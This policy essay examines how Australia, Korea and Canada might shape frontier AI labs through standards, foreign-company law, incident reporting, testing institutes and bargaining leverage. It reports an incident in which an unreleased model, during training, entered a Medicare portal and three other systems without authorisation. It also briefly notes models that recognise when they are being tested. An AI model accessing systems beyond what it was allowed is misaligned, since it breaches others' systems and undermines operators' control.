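A standard changes a company's behaviour when someone with power over the company refers to it. Legislators can do this most directly. Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. California's Senate Bill 53 is weaker but applies specifically to frontier labs. It requires the largest ones to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which standards. In the notice on the final draft of the Korean-led specification, ISO and IEC tell reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to documents of this kind.

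Cybersecurity offers clearer examples than AI of standards used in purchasing and insurance. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for certain contracts involving sensitive or personal information. The certificate covers a short list of basic protections, such as installing software updates. Smaller British organisations that certify their whole business can also get cyber insurance with the certificate. A government could make a similar demand of companies that sell it AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's accreditation service certify testing firms, so that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure know whom to hire.

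A company can also adopt a standard as its own policy. In January 2025 Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Singapore runs a national accreditation programme for the same standard. Auditors examine a company's responsibilities, risk assessments and records, so certification provides little evidence about whether a particular model could help someone attack a power grid. Labs will most readily adopt voluntary standards that describe what they already do, so governments have good reason to use the other routes when they want labs to change their practices.

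### Is five years too slow?

The standard that came out of ETRI's project has not kept pace with frontier models. The project began about two years before ChatGPT was released, and by the time ISO and IEC published the standard, companies were selling agents that wrote software and used computers by themselves. The standard leaves text-generating systems to a part that doesn't yet exist. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner.

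The usual reply is that a standard for methods ages more slowly than one for thresholds. For example, a standard that set a pass mark on the original version of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, would have become useless once GPT-6 Astra got full marks. If the standard had instead required testers to use recent software flaws, it would have led them to the rebuilt version, which was still hard for the model. California's computing threshold for frontier developers is becoming outdated in the same way as the pass mark.

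The reply is convincing for statistics and record-keeping. Separating the questions used for adjustment from those used for the final result was good practice long before language models existed, and it still will be in 2031. The reply is less convincing for other methods. Testers have only recently had to worry about models that recognise a test, and the Network's guidance says that how to measure this when the model doesn't mention it is an open research question. A committee that fixed a procedure now would probably choose the wrong one. For such subjects, guidance that members can rewrite every year is safer than a specification, and code is safer still because they can correct it in an afternoon.

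An agency can therefore try out a method in shared software, describe it in guidance once several institutes have used it, and take it to ISO when it stops changing. Korea and Singapore have the people and contacts to do all three. Australia and Canada could join at the last stage through the red-teaming project. The final vote on the Korean-led specification opened about five months before publication. If the red-teaming project follows the same pattern, its drafting will close around July 2027, which gives Australian and Canadian institutes about seven months to get their testers' experience into the text.

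## Legal powers over companies based abroad

A technical standard binds a frontier lab only when someone with power over the lab requires the lab to follow it. Australia's parliament can set conditions that a San Francisco company must meet before selling its models to Australians, even though it has no say over how the company trains them. Countries regulate most foreign products this way. For example, an Australian official can keep an unsafe Japanese car off the road without any authority over the factory that built it.

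A law that applies to companies based abroad has to define which companies it covers, state what they must do and give someone the means to penalise them. Penalties are easiest to collect from a company with a subsidiary or a data centre in the country. If a company has only customers there, the law can require it to appoint a local representative, or forbid banks, ministries and other local organisations from buying its service.

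### Testing, reporting and publishing

A duty to be tested requires a company to let someone else examine its model, or at least to provide the results of an examination. Its value depends on who does the testing, how much access they get and whether a bad result has any consequences. A duty to report incidents requires a company to tell the government when something has gone wrong. This takes little effort until there is an incident, but it works only if the company notices the failure and admits it. A duty to publish a safety plan requires a company to state which risks it looks for and what it will do about them. Outsiders can then hold the company to its plan, but the company decides what the plan says.

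A small country would like such duties to improve the model everywhere, but scholars cited by Schwab and colleagues disagree about whether they can. Europe's data protection law changed practice worldwide because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Christoph argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving Europeans thorough risk documents and others almost nothing. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

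Both can be right because they describe different duties. Documents given privately to one government can stay with that government. But if Australian testing reveals a way around a model's safeguards, the developer will probably fix it for all its customers, since they all use the same model.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's government had planned some AI legislation before it had a domestic incident to respond to. On 18 June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* calls this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. The model also reached three other systems.

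OpenAI learned of the incident in August. It told the government on 10 September in an email written with the help of AI and sent to a generic public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which collects Australian press reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He later said the incident was minor in terms of personal privacy, because nothing indicated that the model had obtained anyone's personal details, but that an incident elsewhere could be more serious.

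OpenAI published an apology on 29 September and conceded that it should have responded better. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

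Mandatory reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. The government learned of the incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the incident. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have learned one to five weeks earlier. Only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened the time before discovery.

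The government commissioned a rapid review of whether Australia's laws, reporting channels and government networks were adequate for an incident like this. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, the prime minister's department led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia (the agency that runs Medicare) and the AI Safety Institute. In this review, the institute helped examine the government's arrangements rather than the model. OpenAI was conducting its own internal assessment of the breach.

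On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The government published them without the findings behind them, so the institute's contribution is impossible to judge. Several recommendations are cautious. One is that the government should "consider" mandatory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Another concerns legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. A third is that officials explore a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendations created no new duty.

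The recommendation on near misses may prove the most useful. Schwab and colleagues cite research which found that neither California's law nor the European Union's requires companies to report them. Safety engineers learn a good deal from failures that happened to do no damage, which are usually much more common than harmful ones.

### Australia's six duties

Albanese went further than the review on the same day. In a release titled *New Australian AI safety and security protections*, the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, and Bot Mutiny summarise the duties, companies would have to:

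1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

This plan is not yet law. When Albanese first announced AI standards in July, he expected a bill in early 2027, according to ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The November announcement added the safety duties to that bill, which also covers data centres' energy use and payment for copyright material. A dispute over either could delay the safety rules.

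The plan is a marked change from the approach in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, which relies on existing law plus targeted additions where needed. The plan includes all three kinds of duty, but most of the detail is missing. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that a frontier AI company means a developer of the "most technologically advanced models". Parliament will need a more exact definition so that companies know whether the law applies to them. The list of duties also doesn't settle who counts as independent, how early an evaluation must take place or what happens if a model does badly.

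The bill's drafters will also have to decide whether the duties attach to a product or to a company. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, so a law about products offered to Australians wouldn't have covered it. It would have been covered by a law requiring any company that sells AI in Australia to control all its models, including those still in training. The first duty covers every stage of development, which suggests the broader version. However, when journalists asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the planned rules, he did not answer directly.

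Australia's plan does not include a power to stop a release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". Australia's plan would at least partly provide for model access and incident reporting. But unless the bill adds a power to prevent a dangerous release, the regulator could only punish one afterwards.

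In an October letter to Albanese, members of Australia's parliamentary inquiry from both main parties recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. They also wanted companies to be allowed to train models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to new models. The inquiry's final report in November again favours conditions on such training, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Such conditions would take effect only once a company decided to train a frontier model in Australia.

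### Korea's Act and Canada's missing one

Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Its safety duties cover AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure California uses, and that meet further criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't require them to let anyone else test the model.

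Large foreign companies with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative, whom the ministry can hold to these duties. The thresholds for revenue and number of Korean users are low enough to include the biggest American labs.

The ministry has weak powers to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a violation. If the company ignores the order, the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly A$33,000. OpenAI spent that much on research and development every 40 seconds in 2025. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign lab that complies will do so to protect its reputation, its government contracts or its relationship with the ministry.

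The Act gives Korea's AI Safety Institute a supporting role, which includes analysing risks, researching evaluation criteria and methods, and helping companies meet the safety duties. Only the ministry can investigate and punish. The institute could still have considerable influence, because officials who receive a long technical report on a model's risks will need someone to assess its quality.

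Canada nearly had a law before either of the other countries. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, with fines for the worst offences of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. In 2023 the responsible minister proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, signalled that the new government would put less emphasis on regulation. Canada's institute therefore has no law aimed at frontier developers to enforce or advise on.

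| | Australia | Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Plan of November 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Models or companies covered | Developers of the most advanced models | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | None |
| Independent testing | Planned | Not required | None |
| Incidents | Rapid notice to government | Company must monitor and respond | None |
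| Safety plan | To be published | Results go to the ministry | None |
| Penalty | "Significant", amount not set | Up to 30 million won | None |

### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Korea and Canada are fairly typical. For their mapping of twenty AI middle powers, Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in force or under discussion up to 30 July 2026. They counted individual provisions rather than whole documents, so that a strategy with a chapter on safety didn't score the same as a statute with enforceable duties. Each provision had to fall into one of four areas: assessing systemic risks; evaluating models; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. If a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that as a finding.

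Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, and eleven address all four, but only five have more than one provision in every area. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Most prohibitions cover what a person does with an AI system, and these outnumber prohibitions on what a system is able to do by nearly four to one. Officials therefore usually have to wait for someone to cause harm before they can act.

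The percentages come from a working paper and give a trivial clause the same weight as a major one, so 22 percent doesn't measure how close these countries are to effective regulation. The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the count, is that none of these jurisdictions outside the European Union imposed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Australia could be the first to do so if it enacts its fourth duty in a strong form.

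A separate assessment supports the finding on incident reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, used public information to rate 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better on setting up institutions than on checking whether companies complied.

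These findings are consistent with the sceptical argument by Anton Leicht that Schwab and colleagues set out to test. Leicht argues that the European Union has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that foreign technology rules worked best when few people in Washington were paying attention. The mapping can't refute him, because it records which rules exist, not whether any company has changed a model in response. It does suggest that most middle powers have never tried the kind of law he expects to fail.

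### What scientists add to a law

A duty to allow independent evaluation demands little of a company if the evaluation isn't rigorous. A research agency or safety institute can make three contributions here that a regulator's lawyers can't easily make.

The first is to write the test. The law might prohibit models that pose an unacceptable cyber risk, but someone then has to decide which tasks to set, how much computing to allow, whether the safeguards are on or off, and what result would be a problem. Parliament can't put those details in a statute because they would soon be out of date. It can instead have the institute keep the test current, and the sixth Australian duty, on responding to updated standards, leaves room for this.

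The second is to judge other people's evaluations. Suppose a company hires a private firm, which runs an agent on 200 realistic office tasks and reports that it never took an unauthorised action. Because rare failures are easy to miss, this result shows only that the agent probably misbehaves in fewer than one task in 67. The firm would need about 3,000 clean runs to show a rate below one in a thousand. An official without statistical training could easily accept the report as proof of safety, and the company's lawyers would have no reason to correct the mistake.

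Reviewing evaluations is probably the best use of a small institute. A team of 30 can't test every new model thoroughly, but it can read every report, ask for the logs, and repeat a few of the tests that look suspicious. Reviewing also requires less early access than full testing does.

The third is to investigate incidents. Plane crash investigators work from the flight recorder, and the closest equivalent for an AI agent is the full log of what it did. Interpreting that log takes skills that evaluators use every day, but the company holds it, and an institute without legal powers has to ask for it. A regulator that can demand the log but can't interpret it would need the institute's expertise, and the institute would need the regulator's legal powers.

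### One body or two?

Albanese's government has said that the new regulator would work alongside the AI Safety Institute. How closely they would work together will be unclear until the government publishes a bill.

There is a good case for combining regulation and testing in one agency. Australia has few people who can test a frontier model, and if two agencies competed for them, neither would have enough. A combined agency could use its legal powers to get the models and records its scientists need, which is roughly how the European AI Office is meant to operate. Australia already has this arrangement for medicines. The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates them and checks products on the market in its own laboratories.

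The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that it helps keep companies candid. They show the British institute their unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and they would be more guarded if the testers could fine them. Any awkward result might become evidence in court, so lawyers would want to read it before publication. In aviation, Australia has one agency to enforce the rules and another, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, to investigate accidents without assigning blame. Courts generally can't use the bureau's reports as evidence, which makes it easier for pilots and airlines to speak frankly.

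The rapid review leaned towards this second model, at least for information that companies volunteer. Its recommendation on disclosures refers to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which let a company that asks the Signals Directorate for help during a cyberattack share details with limits on how regulators can use them against it. If the bill extended the idea to AI, the institute could receive reports of near misses in confidence, while the regulator received mandatory incident reports. The regulator would still have to give the institute access to any logs it demanded from companies.

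Which department hosts these bodies matters as much as how many there are. Canada's lapsed bill would have let the innovation minister appoint an official from the minister's own department as AI commissioner. Critics objected that the department would be policing the industry it was supposed to promote. Australia's institute already has a milder version of this problem. Combining it with the regulator inside the industry department would make the conflict worse, since penalising a company could then drive away an investment the minister had been trying to attract.

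### When a company would rather leave

A condition on market access works only if the company would rather accept it than give up the market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company took ChatGPT offline there, made changes and restored it about four weeks later. Facebook, by contrast, blocked news in Australia in February 2021 rather than accept a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. After Canada passed a similar law, Facebook's owner Meta began blocking news there in August 2023.

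In the news disputes, the company faced large payments for material it could do without. Australia's planned duties look less burdensome. The biggest labs already publish safety frameworks, two of them have let outside assessors in, and OpenAI has said it would support a reporting rule and work with the government on the bill. A lab is unlikely to give up the Australian market to avoid having to report within three days. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, as So reports. That seems too pessimistic about the reporting and publishing duties, because Italy's regulator was effective even though Italy had no place in the supply chain either.

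Testing before release is harder to require, because a company may be unable to comply even if it wants to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had finished with them. If an Australian law had made testing by the institute a condition of release, both companies would have had to refuse their own government's request, break Australian law or launch late in Australia, and they would almost certainly have launched late. Australian hospitals and banks would then have had to wait for the models best at finding flaws in their software, while attackers elsewhere could already use them.

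Good drafting could avoid most of these clashes. The bill could let a company rely on an evaluation by an American agency or a private assessor, provided the company gave Australia's institute the full report and answered its questions. The institute would not run its own tests before release, but it could still reject a poor evaluation. The bill could also let the institute test the model after release. These provisions would not help if the US government objected to the report leaving the United States.

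The American government might also object to the law itself. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that fell mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. A safety rule is easier to defend than a tax, especially after an American company's model has entered a government system, but a large fine on OpenAI could provoke the same reaction. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines work against companies this rich, and told the Guardian that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

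Unlike a condition on market access, criminal law can still apply after a company leaves the market. If OpenAI stopped selling in Australia, its models could still damage an Australian website from a computer in the United States. A regulator that could only threaten to exclude the company from the market would have no leverage left, but an offence of failing to prevent harm could still apply because the damage would occur in Australia. To put an executive in California on trial, though, Australia would need the American government to extradite that person.

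## Bargaining position

A government that can't compel a foreign lab may still be able to trade with it. Australia could offer land and electricity for a data centre, and Korean companies make memory chips that AI processors need. In return, either country could ask for terms that a memorandum of understanding rarely includes, such as guaranteed access to new models before release. The terms it gets will depend on its *bargaining position*, meaning what each side would lose without a deal, because the side with less to lose can hold out for more.

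### What each side can fall back on

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. Each side gets its fallback (what it would have had without the deal) plus half the surplus (the extra value the deal creates).

Suppose a deal between a lab and a country is worth 100. Without it, the lab could make a deal elsewhere worth 40, and the country could use older models worth 10 to it. These alternatives total 50, so the deal creates a surplus of 50. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the country gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the lab gets 65. If the lab's alternative falls to 20, the surplus rises to 70 and the country gets 10 + 35 = 45, even though it is offering nothing new.

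The equal split comes from maximising the product of the two sides' gains. If the country receives *x*, it gains *x* − 10 and the lab gains 60 − *x*. The product (*x* − 10)(60 − *x*) is largest halfway between 10 and 60, at 35. Nash proved that only this rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the parties never settle on one outcome when another would be better for both.

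In general the country gets (100 + *c* − *l*)/2, where *c* is its own fallback and *l* is the lab's. Raising its own fallback by 10 therefore gains the country 5, the same as cutting the lab's by 10. Better open-weight models raise every country's fallback at once, without any government having to make threats.

The formula also shows when a threat backfires. If the country threatened to cut off a supply the lab needs, the lab's fallback would drop from 40 to 20, but the lost sales would reduce the country's fallback from 10 to −20. The country would end up with (100 − 20 − 20)/2 = 30, less than the 35 it would get without the threat.

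Nash's model has only two parties. The most important one it leaves out here is the US government, which can cancel a deal between a country and a lab, as it showed in June 2026. A country that wants secure access therefore has to bargain with Washington as well as with the lab. The model also assumes that both sides know each other's alternatives and keep their promises. A lab usually knows how many other sites it could build on, but a ministry seldom does, and Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is not legally binding.

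The single number also doesn't show what the country receives. A government could take its 45 entirely in jobs and tax revenue and ask for nothing on safety. Industry ministries will probably do that unless somebody tells the cabinet what else to ask for.

### Who controls what the labs need

Korea's strongest source of leverage is memory chips. AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data, and two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) identifies further leverage in the lithography machines, optics, wafers and production equipment that American industry buys from Europe and Japan. Private companies own all of these assets. Governments can refuse export licences, but US rules also apply to some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.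 The Dutch government's restrictions on lithography machine sales targeted China, and it imposed them largely at Washington's urging.

Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on governing AI at home. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that using it would be "economically suicidal". Chips made up more than a fifth of Korea's exports in 2025, so an embargo would hurt Korea immediately, while a lab could keep running the processors it already had. Brookings advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to present mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. Korea would still have leverage under this approach, because Washington can work out how much losing Korean memory would hurt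 without being threatened.

Australia and Canada have minerals such as lithium, nickel and rare earths. Their states and provinces own most of these minerals and license companies to mine them, while the federal governments control exports. Frontier labs buy almost no minerals directly, so the natural partner is the US government, which wants to rely less on China. Australia has already used part of this bargaining power by agreeing in October 2025 to work with the United States on mining and refining.

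Sites and electricity matter more directly to the labs. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. It thinks this would also help the companies, because assets abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government. A federal minister can't provide a site alone, because state and provincial governments usually control planning permission and often the power grid. A lab can also seek competing offers from Alberta, Queensland, Norway and Texas. The host's position improves once the company has spent billions on a building it can't move, but the specific promises need to be in the contract before then.

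A government also controls access to its market and what its own departments buy. Australia, Canada and Korea each account for roughly 2 percent of the world economy, so a lab could do without any one of them. Europe's buying power is far greater. Public authorities in the European Union spend about 2 trillion euros a year, or 13.6 percent of the EU's economic output, according to Brookings. As Forethought argues, wider use of frontier AI means that companies lose more by cutting a country off, but the country loses more too. In Nash's terms, both fallbacks get worse, and the country gains only if the lab's worsens more. A government is in a stronger position if its hospital system can switch to another model within a day than if that system is built around a single American product.

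Forethought also suggests investing in the companies. Australian and Canadian pension funds have the money, but their trustees have a duty to invest for their members' retirement. They couldn't easily sell a good holding or keep a bad one to help a minister negotiate.

Talent is the hardest of these assets for a government to withhold, because researchers decide where they work. Canada trained many of the researchers behind modern AI, and plenty of them work in California. A government can help its own institute by making it more attractive for scientists to stay, but it can't credibly threaten a lab with keeping them at home.

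### Neutral ground

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth about US$10 million, suggests that middle powers could also help verify any agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI development. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, and a third country wouldn't need to own anything the labs buy to help provide it.

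The monitoring of nuclear tests offers an encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, Britain helped to build seismic arrays at Yellowknife in Canada and Warramunga in Australia to detect underground explosions. From 1976, an international group of government scientists met in Geneva on Sweden's initiative and worked out how such stations could form a global monitoring network. Sweden, Canada and Australia had no nuclear weapons, but their public institutions had good seismologists, who knew what a treaty could verify years before diplomats agreed on one.

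AI training is harder to monitor than nuclear testing because seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion on another continent but can't detect a training run. Inspectors would need permission to enter the data centre or put equipment inside it. They would also need the trust of both sides, and China is unlikely to regard three American allies as neutral. Singapore is a better candidate. Atlas Institute (2025) describes it as a hub where Google and Meta run research centres alongside Alibaba and Huawei, but adds that other countries can't fully copy its model, which depends on its wealth, efficiency and political position.

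For now there is also no agreement to verify. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed on nothing significant, according to Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). An agency could still do some of the research in advance, such as how to check what a data centre is computing without seeing its secrets. That work would take years, so it would be a mistake to wait for a treaty before starting.

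### What an agency brings to a negotiation

Public research agencies own almost none of these sources of leverage, apart from the expertise that a verification scheme would need. CSIRO, for example, has no mines, and ETRI has no memory factories. The agencies can still help the governments that control some of these sources.

An agency can first measure how well the country would manage without the best closed model. Suppose it collects 200 typical tasks from hospitals, courts and tax offices, and finds that the best closed model completes 180 of them and the best open-weight model 160. Losing access to the closed model would then reduce the number of tasks completed by about a ninth. A minister who believes the country can't function without the newest American model will accept almost any terms, but seeing those figures would make it easier to wait for better ones. The agency might also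 find a larger gap than the minister hoped, for example in cyber defence, and the government would then know where access is worth paying for.

The agency can then make the request precise. "Access to frontier models" could mean an ordinary account. Testers might draft a clause asking for each new model twenty working days before release with safeguards off, written notice if the company expects to withdraw the model, and permission to keep the logs, which many negotiators wouldn't know to request.

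Checking that the company has kept its side of the agreement also takes technical work. The company could supply an early version of a model for testing and then release a more capable one. To detect this, the institute could put the same 400 questions to both versions. With success rates near 80 percent, chance would rarely produce a gap above 6 percentage points, so the institute could treat a larger gap as a warning. This test would miss smaller changes, and safeguards on the public version could explain some of the gap.

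If a testing institute helps to win a large data centre deal with an AI company, its own department will be unhappy when the institute later reports that the company's model is dangerous. The institute's testers should therefore advise on the terms of such deals and leave the signing to someone else.

### Four futures

How much a country needs frontier access depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sort the possibilities by how fast the best models improve and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats much the same gap as a central uncertainty for national strategies, and asks which uses need only "good enough" AI.

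In what Carnegie calls Chokepoint World, a few labs make rapid gains that nobody else can copy, and the United States has both the motive and the means to restrict who uses the results. Winter-Levy advises some middle powers in this scenario to find a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. A testing agency on its own is least useful here because it can't examine the models that matter. It helps most as part of a larger negotiation, where it can tell a government with chips to offer exactly which access to demand.

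The other three worlds are Tiered Access, Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage. Tiered Access presumably combines slow progress with a large gap, so the best models remain scarce but change less often. An agency has time to earn a place in the upper tier by vetting its staff, building a secure facility and developing tests the labs want. Even a standard that takes five years to write might still be relevant when it is published.

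Transform or Die seems to describe the world in which progress is fast and the gap between frontier and open models is small. Soon after dangerous abilities appear at the frontier, they appear in models that anyone can download. An agency can therefore test anything important without a lab's permission, and hospitals and electricity companies badly need its warnings. But it would struggle to keep up, since a team of 30 would have to examine a new and more dangerous open model every few weeks. Shared test ranges would be more useful here than any agreement with a lab.

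Adopt for Advantage covers the remaining case, in which progress is slow and the gap is small. Most countries can get good models cheaply and compete on how well they use them. An agency would mainly help public bodies choose products and check that these work in local languages and under local law. This is worthwhile, but it has the least to do with frontier safety.

Carnegie acknowledges that its two variables aren't fully independent and that the world may move from one quadrant to another. The premium also depends on how fast models improve. An open model a few months behind is a good substitute when little changes in that time, but not when those months separate GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Britain's hardest cyber range, from GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time. In late 2026, open models' lag in hacking ability is down to a few months, as in Transform or Die, but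 Washington has started to control access, as in Chokepoint World.

Winter-Levy concludes that leverage in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. Such a bet takes a long time, as Taiwan's did. A test range takes months to build and is useful in all four worlds, though it gives the country much less power.

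### The case against trying to steer

Leicht would spend the effort elsewhere. The argument is addressed to AI safety advocates, who in Leicht's view have treated middle powers mainly as a means of influencing the United States and China. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Two countries develop frontier AI, and outsiders can influence them only through market rules, treaties or pressure.
2. None of these works against a great power that objects, and they will work less well as politicians pay more attention to AI.
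3. Trying costs safety advocates credibility, both in Washington and at home.
4. Advocates have limited people, money and goodwill, so whatever they spend on steering foreign labs isn't available for other work.
5. Middle powers face serious dangers from AI that they can reduce at home.
6. Advocates should therefore help middle powers prepare for AI and stop trying to control how others build it.

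The second premise is well supported for binding rules. If a European requirement became very burdensome, a developer could ask the US administration to retaliate, and Leicht doubts that Europe would persist. Leicht also dismisses a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI, which many of the most powerful decision-makers may never have heard of.

The premise is weaker when a lab welcomes the influence. The British institute got its results by offering labs something useful, and companies fixed flaws it had found before release. After one of its models entered an Australian government website, OpenAI said it had added monitoring during training. OpenAI had discovered the incident itself and might have made the change anyway, but a frontier lab still changed how it develops models after harm in a middle power. Nearly all of Leicht's examples are attempts to constrain a company, so they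 provide little evidence about testing that a company wants.

The third premise only partly applies to agencies. Leicht reports that in the United States, safety advocates must defend themselves against the charge of importing "European-style" regulation. At home they look willing to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. An institute inside a government department doesn't campaign, so it has less of that reputation. It could still lose its budget if ministers concluded that it was spending Australian money mainly to improve a Californian product.

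Leicht's most persuasive argument is for work at home. Rich middle-power populations will be attractive targets for criminals, and their governments may be slow to prepare. The United States might respond to a dangerous model by regulating it, but most other countries can't, so they have to strengthen their defences. If AI displaced large numbers of workers, an AI great power could tax its labs and redistribute the money, whereas a middle power would lose the revenue abroad. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) develops the same thought more hopefully, arguing that middle powers can compete, and perhaps lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

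The choice in the fourth premise is much less stark for a research agency, though, than for an advocacy group. An engineer who wants to protect a water company has to know what the newest models can do to its control systems, and the test that shows this might also lead a lab to tighten its safeguards. An agency can therefore choose its tests by what the country needs and send the results to the developer at almost no extra cost. It would face Leicht's trade-off only if it spent much of its budget on persuading foreigners.

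### The replies

Supporters of a bigger role for middle powers disagree with Leicht on different points. The Astralis Foundation disputes that other countries are bystanders. It points to their place in the chip and robotics supply chains, their capital and markets, and their record: the European Union's rules for frontier companies, Britain's first safety institute, and a research agenda that Singapore drew up with American and Chinese scientists. Leicht regards the EU rules as a failure, and the British institute and the Singapore agenda show influence over how people study AI safety more than over what the labs do. Astralis lists Leicht as one of its advisers, so the two camps are closer than they seem from their arguments.

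Canadian discussions in June 2026 were more cautious. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting of policy advisers and advocates at the British High Commission in Ottawa, about a week after the order against Anthropic. One adviser thought that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser thought Canada didn't have the right "chips" (apparently in the poker sense) to make such a demand, and concluded that it needed a coalition. Leicht would agree that Canada lacks leverage but doubt that a coalition would provide it.

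Another speaker, who had recently returned from California, said that people working on frontier models were very concerned about the pace, distrusted the American government and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". If that is right, a middle-power institute has allies inside the labs, which Leicht doesn't account for. But this is one anonymous person's account of other people's views, and those employees don't decide how their companies respond when Washington objects.

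Brookings doesn't expect middle powers to steer frontier labs either, but it wants them to keep enough capacity and choice to depend on others without becoming subordinate to them. It sees the best opening in AI for factories, transport, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, where buyers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Leicht could agree with most of this, and in the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* even proposes that allied democracies build frontier models together, for about US$500 billion over four years.

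The proposed spending is roughly 0.6 percent a year of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. It is also less than five American companies will spend on capital projects in 2026 alone, which Brookings puts at more than US$700 billion. Leicht's essay also allows that countries in a position of strength might one day influence AI development, so the dispute is largely about order. Leicht wants middle powers to build strength in their own interest before asking for safety, while Astralis wants to fund people who would do both at once.

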